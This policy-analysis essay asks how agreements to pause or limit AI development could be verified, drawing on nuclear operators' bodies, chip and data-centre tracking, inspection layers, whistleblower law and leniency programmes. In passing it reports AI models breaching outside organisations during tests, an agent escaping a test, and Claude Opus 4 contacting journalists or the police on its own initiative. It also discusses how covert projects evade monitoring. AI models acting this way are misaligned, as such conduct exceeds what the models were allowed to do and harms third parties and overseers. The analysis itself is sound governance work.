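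OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also working on an industry standards body, according to Business Today, which cites reporting by The Information. Altman reportedly told employees that they would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead. The nuclear utilities did not wait for legislation either, but the NRC already licensed every plant when they founded INPO. Without an equivalent regulator, the AI body would need its own sanctions. Members could, for example, refuse to share security warnings with a company that failed an inspection, but joint action against a competitor would again create an antitrust risk.

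The government could still put a regulator behind these schemes. The accord's text says that turning its steps into law may make sense. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, which means by the start of February 2027. The president described the accord as self-policing, so the task force may not recommend many legal requirements.

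### Operators on both sides of the Cold War

The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, showed nuclear operators that an accident in one country could also harm the industry in others. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the following year, and Italy closed its plants, although it did not use the type of reactor that exploded. In May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall fell, operators from East and West met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It is based in London and has about 130 members. Like INPO, it sends teams of experienced staff from other operators to review plants, and it keeps their reports confidential.

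Soviet and American operators could work together in WANO because it required little of their governments. It dealt with the safety of civilian power stations and not with weapons, so no state had to give up a military advantage by letting foreign engineers visit a control room.

WANO also has less power over its members than INPO has. Its members worldwide share no insurer that acts on its reviews, and no international regulator can close a plant. Tepco, the Japanese company that ran the Fukushima plant, belonged to WANO when a tsunami led to meltdowns there in 2011. Afterwards the members agreed to more frequent reviews and widened them to cover preparation for severe accidents.

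American and Chinese AI companies could exchange accident reports as nuclear operators do, for instance by telling one another how an agent escaped from a test. Even that would be harder for AI companies, because a detailed account of a failure can reveal how a company trains its models. Both governments would also want a say in what their companies shared. WANO's record gives no reason to expect companies to bring about a pause in AI development, since none of its reviews required a country to stop building something its rival was also building.

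## How visible private and state-run AI programmes are to outsiders

WANO's teams enter nuclear power stations with the operators' permission, and METR's staff work inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. A rival that suspects cheating seldom gets such access, so it has to rely on observability, meaning what outsiders can learn about a programme without its consent. Observability determines how likely a party's cheating is to be detected if it admits no inspectors.

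How much outsiders can learn depends on who they are. Newspaper readers know little about OpenAI's research, while California's attorney general can subpoena the company's documents. No court can make the American and Chinese governments share their files with each other. Foreign spies may see more of a private company than its own customers do. Weaknesses in existing American data centres could doom a government superintelligence project from the start, according to a report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

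Outsiders can detect a large facility much more easily than they can find out its purpose. In 2005 American analysts noticed a big unidentified building in satellite pictures of the Syrian desert, but they concluded that it was a nuclear reactor only in 2007, after obtaining photographs of the inside. The purpose of a data centre is even harder to determine, because the same chips can train a stronger model one week and serve customers the next. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a "large leap" between locating a data centre and knowing its use.

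### Comparing the signals

| Signal | Private company in the United States | State-run programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales and company records identify most large owners | Records are patchier, though purchases still leave traces |
| Buildings and power | Satellites, permits and utility records | Satellites, with fewer public documents |
| Staff | Job adverts, public profiles and moves between rivals | Secrecy rules limit all of these |
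| Product releases | Anyone can test a released model | There may be none |
| Revenue and filings | Listed companies report every quarter | Budgets may be secret |
| Published research | Much less than in 2020 | Whatever the state allows |

Chips are the best starting point for outsiders tracking AI programmes because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need, one firm makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced processors. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

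China's total is less certain than these figures suggest, because smugglers have evaded American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that computing power equal to that of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. The range is this wide even though Washington has been trying to stop the trade for years.

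Trade and procurement records give outsiders a partial view. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, and linked most of the institutions buying such chips to the Chinese government and defence industry. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or fewer than 500 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, which is a tiny fraction of Epoch AI's estimate. Investigators can evidently show that a state's institutions are buying restricted chips without being able to count how many.

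Large data centres are easy to detect. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the largest one in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 MW in September, roughly seven times as much. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW but are much less reliable at finding smaller ones. The 10 MW figure comes from one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

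Satellites can photograph a company's data centre as easily as a ministry's. The main difference is that an American developer leaves a public record, because it needs permits and a power supply, and its neighbours may object in public. Even so, Epoch AI's catalogue of frontier data centres accounts for only 15% of the world's AI chips, because it covers the largest and best-documented sites. Strider's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* puts the capacity of China's AI data centres at more than double the government's official target for 2025. Strider sells this kind of intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in alarming figures. If the estimate is right, China's published plans were a poor guide to what it built.

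A company that wants customers must show them its products. Some Chinese developers also release their models' weights, so foreign researchers can run those models on their own machines, which they cannot do with Claude. In this respect, a private Chinese company can be easier to examine than an American one. A military programme has no customers and need not release anything.

Revenue and filings reveal more about a company's size than about its research. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must publish quarterly accounts and disclose major events. These can show that spending on computing has risen, but not which experiments it paid for. Unlisted companies can disclose much less. States can keep budgets secret, though they may later become public. According to OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), a machine-written summary and therefore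 weak evidence, the US government secretly approved $9 billion for its intelligence agencies' AI chips and infrastructure. The figure was public by May.

Published research used to be one of the best ways for outsiders to follow AI programmes. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published in 2022 how a model's capabilities grow with computing power and data. The essay urges companies to return to that openness. A sudden stop in publication can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that the Americans were building a bomb. A rival can infer much less from an AI company's silence, because every company already has commercial reasons to keep its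 methods secret.

### Models that outsiders never see

The models that only a company's own staff use are the hardest part of a private programme to observe. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. That month, Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that nobody outside could try the model, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do.

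The public learned about another internal model only because it helped break into Hugging Face's computers. It was one of the two OpenAI models behind the attack, and was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted it.

Outsiders' limited view of unreleased models matters most near the self-improvement threshold, when a new model may be most valuable for building the next one. A company could then move far ahead without releasing anything. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop in July 2025, calls the growing automation of AI research a "potential source of major strategic surprise", though the experts disagreed about how likely that is. Embedded evaluators can give outsiders a better view of the companies that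 admit them.

States also suspect one another of hiding their most advanced AI. In 2025 a member of the US-China Commission said he assumed that China's best AI was "behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). He recommended making this assumption "at all times", as a precaution rather than a finding. If both governments plan on that basis, each will fear a secret programme whether or not the other has one. A low chance of detection therefore increases fear of rivals as well as the temptation to gain by cheating.

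An American company differs from a state because its government can use the law to end uncertainty about its AI programme. Officials can demand records, question staff and send inspectors, but rival companies cannot.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The attack on Hugging Face happened on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests only on 20 July and, according to Axios, admitted this publicly the next day. In that admission, OpenAI also named a second victim, the cloud company Modal Labs. The public therefore knew about the attack within five days of its start, and knew that OpenAI was responsible within ten.

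Anthropic's incidents took longer to surface. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest had therefore gone undisclosed for about three months or more. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, when such accidents were already in the news, so the Hugging Face case may have influenced the timing.

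Five days and three months are both short compared with the 13 years for which Moscow explained away the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. But the comparison is too favourable to the companies, because both sets of incidents involved outside organisations with their own computers and security staff, and a secret training run would have no victim to raise the alarm. The record also omits undisclosed incidents, so the true average delay is probably longer. Even a company that wants to report a violation promptly may be unable to. OpenAI had every record of the test but still took about a week after the attack ended to recognise its own agents.

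### What verification could add

Verification begins where observability runs out, with access that the parties grant one another. Baker and colleagues drew on published research, 18 expert interviews and the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They consider rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and they divide the inspector's job into four checks:

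1. The developer produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims.
2. Those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties the rules require.
3. The known data centres did no undeclared work.
4. Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

A cheater will choose the violation that the four checks are least likely to catch, so the overall chance of detection is about that of the weakest check. If three checks would each catch 90% of violations and the search for hidden data centres would catch only 40%, a cheater would hide a data centre and have about a 40% chance of being caught.

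Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. The technical layers could be the most precise, but much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined cheater. Governments could use the human layers sooner, though it is hard to predict how well they would work.

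The chance of catching a violation depends heavily on the number of layers. If each layer had an independent 25% chance of catching a violation in time, the three human layers together would catch it with probability 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, and all six layers with probability 1 − 0.75⁶, or 82%. The human layers would be enough for Gan's example, which needs only 32%, but the first section's other example needs 80% and therefore all six. The 25% is invented, and the human layers may not be independent in practice, because a government that can frighten one researcher into silence can probably frighten the others.

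*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows how demanding the rules could become. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. It would also require monitoring of runs above 10²² operations and of any cluster with the power of 16 H100s, which is about 600 times smaller than the sites satellites reliably find. MIRI calls these numbers guesses.

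Rules this strict would depend on tracking chips from the factory and gathering existing ones into monitored data centres, rather than on satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, keeping new chips from going missing, and finding chips that are already out of sight. They expect the first two to remain manageable and the third to fail first as the limit is lowered. It will have to be lowered because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computing power. They cannot rule out that a determined state has hidden even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

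Some AI research needs few chips, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses other ways to check compliance. These include interviews with researchers, financial records that show hiring or chip rentals, and international inspection bodies, which would be less likely than national ones to favour their own side. Monitoring published papers might catch those who break research restrictions openly, but it would do little to detect a secret project.

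### Estimates of the chance of finding a covert state project

Nobody has measured how often a secret AI project would escape detection, and the available estimates come mostly from one group. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* imagines a US–China agreement, "Plan A", under which both countries trace existing chips, move them to jointly audited data centres and send auditors into chip factories. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario, the forecasters think this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and a country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, similarly estimate that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. The monitoring equipment would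 cost single-digit billions of dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

The scenario hopes for 98.5% precision, which leaves a margin of 1.5%, or about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips. The range in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, more than four times that margin if the two units are roughly comparable. Outsiders could not come close to the scenario's precision without China's cooperation. The forecasters assume China would open its chip factories and sales records, so their figure applies to a working agreement and is little guide to what the United States could see today.

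The decade is far longer than the 8.6 months a cheating follower takes to catch up in Gan's model, mainly because the Plan A cheater has less computing power. Gan's follower can use its country's ordinary supply, while the Plan A cheater has only what it managed to hide. Verification can therefore raise the detection probability p and also shrink the prize G by leaving the cheater with few chips, which helps even if the hidden project is never found.

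The forecasters also give a covert project less than a 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win, according to a passage that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog. This is a joint probability, so it cannot serve as a value for p. A joint figure of 10% would mean a 50% chance of staying hidden if a hidden project had a 20% chance of progressing fast enough, but a 100% chance of staying hidden if that chance were 10%.

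Slowing the United States would benefit a rival country even if the rival's own secret project failed. This gives the rival a reason to sign Plan A insincerely, but a weaker reason to cheat, because the slowdown comes from the agreement and a secret project would put it at risk. If the United States discovered the project, it would go back to work at full speed.

### When inspection shows too much

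Governments could raise the chance of detection by opening more of their programmes, but they may have good reason to refuse. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an agreement needs enough transparency to assure each side that the other is complying, but not so much that it endangers the side under inspection. Where no level of access satisfies both conditions, the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in great-power competition before the Second World War, in the Cold War and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

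Iraq had to admit UN weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, and it obstructed them for years. The obstruction looked like proof of hidden weapons, but the government also had reason to fear for its survival. American officials admitted in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover for spying on Iraq. The access inspectors needed to check for weapons could also help an enemy attack the country.

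Gan's payoffs can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose every ten percentage points of detection probability require access that causes the inspected country a lasting security loss of 0.3. Reaching 32% would then mean a loss of 0.96, leaving 0.54 of the 1.5 that each country gains by pausing together. Reaching 80% would mean a loss of 2.4, so neither country would sign. Both losses depend on the technology, and an inspection method that revealed less would make a stricter agreement possible.

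Companies face a milder version of this problem, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's first report showed. A company that learned how a rival trains its models could save months of work, but the rival's loss would be mostly commercial. A company can also bind an evaluator by contract, sue over stolen trade secrets and ask a judge to keep documents sealed. A law can make every competitor accept the same inspection. A government whose secrets leak to a rival state has none of these remedies, and the leak may weaken its defences.

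Baker and colleagues want to reduce the conflict by using equipment, vetted by both sides, to check declared work without handing over the model. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that research now could lower both the cost of verification and the security worries about it, but he expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for AI inside weapons.

A frontier AI company's servers can hold both its own trade secrets and a country's military secrets. Lohn told the commission that AI companies have a backlog of thousands of newly found software vulnerabilities, any of which a foreign intelligence service would value. Anthropic could let six METR employees work in its offices without government permission, but the US government would almost certainly object if some of them worked for the Chinese government.

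## Employee whistleblowers and state secrecy

A government can refuse to admit foreign inspectors, but it has to let its own researchers see the work they do, and some of them may object to it. Whistleblowers are current or former members of an organisation who disclose wrongdoing or danger to someone who might stop it. They need knowledge of what is going on, a way to report it, protection from punishment and a recipient with the power to act.

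Company insiders have a fairly good record of exposing fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported losing their job, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. The sample includes only frauds that came out, so it cannot show how many employees stayed silent. Fraud is also plainly illegal, whereas a company that secretly trains a stronger model may break a promise but no law.

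### Protection for insiders at AI companies

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. It covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, and it protects their reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

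A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. An employee who knew only that the company had secretly resumed training would struggle to show that. The employee would be much better protected if the company had written the pause into its published safety framework, because breaking the framework would violate state law, and California's general labour code protects any employee who reports such a violation. Companies that want insiders to help enforce a pause should therefore publish it.

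The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds other gaps. The law does not protect contractors, although AI companies often use them for safety testing. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but legislators removed them, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue for damages. Those who receive an employee's report may be unable to help, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. The report is also exempt from California's public records law, so a rival keeping its own promise might never hear of it.

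In the EU, the AI Office accepts encrypted reports from employees, contractors and suppliers. The office began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), so it can act on these reports. EU protection against retaliation began to cover reports of AI Act violations on the same day. But AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, explains that this protection applies to people whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can report to the office, but would have to rely mainly on the confidentiality of the reporting channel and on American law for protection.

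The AI Office promises whistleblowers feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Even if an employee reported a violation the day it began, a six-month wait would use up about 70% of the 8.6 months that a cheating follower needs in Gan's scenario.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI companies. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill in Congress led by the Republican senator Chuck Grassley, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to the public. It would offer them no rewards. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November, after Grassley had tried in late September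 to pass it without a full vote.

In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that the bill's future was uncertain because Congress had little time left to negotiate it.

The federal bill would also leave gaps that matter for a pause. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), who support the bill, point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it would not cover violations of state law. An employee who reported a company for breaking its Californian safety framework would therefore need to show a wider danger to get federal protection. The bill would usually not cover staff of outside evaluators either, because they work for their own organisation and not for the AI company. This could affect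 METR's staff inside Anthropic and Apollo's team inside OpenAI.

Federal legislation could weaken the current rules. A draft House bill described in Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* would protect whistleblowers but override state laws on model development for three years. If that override reached California's framework rules, employees could no longer report breaches of those rules as legal violations, and these are the easiest violations for them to report.

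### What insiders at AI companies have done

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused to sign even though he stood to lose nearly $2 million. That is about 200 times California's current fine for retaliation. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

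In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. California's SB 53 addresses part of that complaint, but only for some safety staff and very large risks.

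Insiders have continued to speak out in 2026, and some may have lost their jobs for it. In January OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company says she discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. In July, *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, 2026) made public an allegation that Meta had fired two anonymous whistleblowers after they helped a Senate committee. Neither dispute concerns frontier training, and outsiders cannot yet tell who is right, but both would give a researcher considering reporting a secret training run reason to worry.

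Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned publicly about AI. Alberto, who writes a newsletter on the industry, thinks this brought safety concerns into the mainstream and prepared the public for Amodei's essay. A resignation, or a public statement like July's "Pacing the Frontier", can draw attention to a danger without exposing a particular breach. Nolan lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the statement's signatories, so employees who signed it were agreeing with their bosses, whereas an employee who reported a broken pause would probably be accusing them.

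### What states do to insiders

States can make the same disclosure a serious crime. Classification limits secrets to people with clearance and a need to know, so fewer insiders understand the whole programme. The threat of prosecution discourages those who do from speaking out, and many who do so anyway have to go into exile first.

American intelligence staff may take complaints to an inspector general or to Congress's intelligence committees, but giving secrets to a foreign government is a crime. In China, passing state secrets abroad normally carries five to ten years in prison, and courts can impose life imprisonment or death in the most serious cases. Under an agreement between the two countries, the rival government would be the most likely to act on an insider's report of a violation, but making that report would be espionage under the law of the insider's own country.

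The distinction between company and state is also less clear when companies do government work. SB 53 excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A researcher at a private company could therefore lose much of the law's whistleblower protection by moving to a secret government project, even without changing employers.

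Israel's treatment of Mordechai Vanunu shows how far a state may go to punish a whistleblower. Vanunu, a technician at the nuclear centre near Dimona, photographed the inside of the plant before he left in 1985. The Sunday Times published his account in October 1986, about two decades after Israel is thought to have built its first bombs. By then Israeli agents had already lured him from London to Rome, drugged him and taken him to Israel by ship. An Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

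Vanunu's report had little effect even though experts believed it. American intelligence had concluded by 1974 that Israel had nuclear weapons, so his main contribution was evidence that the arsenal was much larger than outsiders had thought. No government penalised Israel as a result. Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had broken no promise that others could enforce.

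The Soviet germ-weapons programme violated the treaty banning such weapons. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. Ken Alibek, who could describe the programme as one of its senior officials, defected in 1992, more than 17 years after the treaty took effect, by which time Yeltsin had already admitted that the programme existed.

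Britain and the United States took Pasechnik seriously, but they raised the matter privately, and the Soviet Union kept denying it. More than two years passed between his defection and Yeltsin's admission, and a cheating follower in Gan's scenario would have caught up long before then.

The number of people who kept quiet is also discouraging. If the Soviet programme employed 30,000 people for the 14 years before Pasechnik left, it produced one defector with his knowledge in 420,000 person-years of work. Most of those workers probably knew only a small part of the programme, so the figure does not measure their courage, but it does show that a large staff does not guarantee an early warning.

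### Rotblat's duty to report

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, wanted to remove the conflict between loyalty and disclosure. He argued that a world without nuclear weapons would need "societal verification" to support inspectors and sensors. Under his proposal, a disarmament treaty would require every member state to pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority. An insider who told that authority about a secret bomb would then be obeying their own country's law.

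A treaty on AI could include the same duty and protect researchers, chip engineers and data centre staff who report hidden projects. They would then have a way to report, someone to report to and, at least on paper, protection. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 contains part of this idea. It requires members to make violations a crime under their own law, but does not require citizens to report them.

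The main objection to societal verification is that a government planning to cheat would control the police who were supposed to protect the whistleblower. It could pass the law and still arrest people who used it. Societal verification would probably work best in countries with independent courts and newspapers, where secrets are already more likely to get out. If only one side's citizens felt free to report, the other side could cheat more safely. The treaty could reduce this problem by letting whistleblowers leave the country with their families, but a suspicious government could still stop them at the border.

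However, arresting a whistleblower would itself be evidence of possible cheating. If a treaty let inspectors interview named researchers in private, a researcher's disappearance would give the other side a reason to demand an explanation. The law could therefore deter some cheating even in a country where few people dared to use it.

### How many insiders it takes

Suppose n insiders know about a violation, and each independently has a chance r of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

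1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If 200 insiders each independently have a 1% chance of disclosing a secret, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 2,000 insiders and a 0.01% chance each, it is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. The first case might resemble a company and the second a state that punishes disclosure harshly. The state has ten times as many insiders, but its secret is safer because each is a hundred times less likely to disclose it.

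These numbers are invented. If every report came in time and led to action, 87% would be enough to deter cheating in the first section's example, which required an 80% chance of detection. The state's 18% would fall short even of the 32% required in Gan's example. At the same 0.01% chance per insider, the state would need about 3,900 insiders to reach 32%.

The formula assumes that insiders decide independently, which is doubtful because employees share a boss, a legal department and knowledge of what happened to the last person who spoke out. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a frightening dismissal silences all 200 company insiders, and otherwise each has a 2% chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 1%, but the chance of at least one report falls from 87% to about 49%. One person's report can also encourage others to come forward.

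A report also has to be believed. If the recipient judges each report separately and has a 50% chance of accepting it, the company's 87% falls to about 63%. If the recipient is equally likely to trust all such insiders or dismiss them all, the 87% falls to about 43%.

People who receive a whistleblower's claims often have good reason to doubt them. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball invented stories about mobile germ-weapons laboratories, and the US government used his claims in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. Although Vanunu had photographs, the Sunday Times spent weeks checking his account with nuclear experts. An AI researcher could bring training logs, but these are easy to fake, so an inspector might have to examine the chips to confirm the story.

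The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak. If each had even a 0.01% chance of telling the public, at least one revelation would have been almost certain. Yet the public learned of the bomb only after the United States dropped one on Hiroshima in August 1945, about three years after the project began.

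One reason is that most of the workers did not know what they were building, because the project's managers deliberately kept each group's work separate. Far fewer than 125,000 people were real insiders. Those who did know were mostly afraid of a German bomb, and the country was at war. Rotblat, who worked on the project, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme. He was one of the few scientists to leave for reasons of conscience, and he did not publish his account of that decision until 1985.

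Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, separately passed information about the bomb to Soviet intelligence. Hall was 19 and acted partly because he feared an American monopoly. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, suspected that some of the intelligence was a trick, so Soviet scientists had to check it. These leaks are perhaps the part of the story most relevant to an agreement between rival states, because the rival learned what the American public did not. But the Soviet Union was recruiting spies, and a government cannot count on having a source in every secret laboratory.

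### If AI systems replace the insiders

AI could reduce the number of people who know about a violation. If automation cut the company's informed staff from 200 to 20, and each still had a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would fall from 87% to about 18%. If it cut the state's informed staff from 2,000 to 200, and each still had a 0.01% chance of reporting, the chance would fall from 18% to about 2%. The drop is far larger for the company because detection there had depended mostly on insiders. Near the self-improvement threshold, a company might therefore be able to keep a secret about as well as a state does now.

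The remaining staff might know more than their predecessors, since each would supervise more of the work. They might also be easier to select for loyalty and to pay well for their silence.

AI systems might report violations themselves. In tests described in Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4, the model sometimes contacted journalists or the police about serious wrongdoing when it had the tools to do so and instructions to act boldly. A developer that meant to cheat could train the model not to do this or block its outside communications. Copies of the same model would tend to make the same choice, so a thousand copies might be little more likely than one to produce a report.

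Embedded evaluators, whose job is to report breaches, could replace some of the lost insiders. If six evaluators each independently had a 50% chance of noticing and reporting a breach, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 98%. If their employer decided for all six, the chance would be 50%, still well above the 18% from the 20 remaining staff. A government can require its companies to admit evaluators, but a rival state has to agree to let them in, and the few insiders left in its laboratories would still risk prison.

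## Amnesty and rewards for those who report a violation

A government can make insiders more likely to report a violation by forgiving their part in it or by paying them. A leniency programme waives or reduces punishment for the first wrongdoer to report. Governments use these programmes mainly against cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices or share out customers. A reward programme pays informants, who may have done nothing wrong, part of the money the wrongdoer has to pay.

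### How leniency breaks a cartel

The US Department of Justice has offered leniency since 1978. In 1993 it made amnesty automatic for the first company to report a cartel that was not yet under investigation. According to the department's *Criminal Enforcement* (2022), the company must report promptly once it discovers the cartel, confess fully, cooperate and do its best to compensate the victims. The company then avoids criminal charges, as do its current directors, officers and employees if they cooperate. A company that forced others to join, or clearly led or started the cartel, does not qualify.

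After an investigation has begun, the first company to come forward can still qualify for leniency if the Department of Justice lacks the evidence for a likely conviction, but its staff lose their automatic protection. A company that needs time to gather evidence can ask for a "marker", which keeps its place in the queue. Individuals can confess on their own behalf under the department's *Leniency Policy for Individuals* if the department has not already learned of the cartel.

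Only the first company to confess gets amnesty, so each has to worry that another will confess before it does. Suppose a cartel will earn a member another $30 million, and a conviction would cost that member $100 million. Staying silent is worth 30 − 100x million dollars on average, where x is the chance that somebody exposes the cartel. Confessing first brings neither the profit nor the punishment, so it is the better choice once x exceeds 30%. If the only risk were a 10% chance that investigators discover the cartel, the company would stay silent. If there is also a 25% chance that its partner will confess, x rises to about 33% and the company should confess. Its partner can make the same calculation, which makes a confession even more likely.

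The penalty for reporting late can be large. *Prosecution and Leniency Programs* (Sauvagnat, 2010) describes the vitamins cartel, which the Justice Department broke in 1999 with the help of one member, Rhône-Poulenc. Hoffmann-La Roche paid a US fine of $500 million and BASF paid $225 million, while Rhône-Poulenc paid nothing.

### When reporting pays an employee

An employee faces a similar choice. Let R be the reward for reporting, C the cost of retaliation, S what the employee gains if the violation stays secret, and E the expected punishment for having kept quiet. Reporting pays when

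R − C > S − E.

Suppose an engineer knows that her AI company is secretly breaking a pause. Her shares will gain $1 million if nobody finds out, and reporting would cost her $2 million in lost pay and job prospects. If she stays silent, there is a 10% chance that she will be caught up in the scandal and lose $500,000, which is an expected loss of $50,000. For reporting to pay better than silence, the reward would have to exceed $1 million − $0.05 million + $2 million = $2.95 million.

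The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-known American reward programme. It pays informants 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with sanctions above $1 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The engineer would need a penalty of nearly $10 million to come out ahead at the top rate, and $29.5 million at the bottom rate. The largest fine for a single violation under the state AI laws is $3 million. Even if those laws paid informants 30%, she would receive only $900,000, which is too little to make up for what she would lose by reporting.

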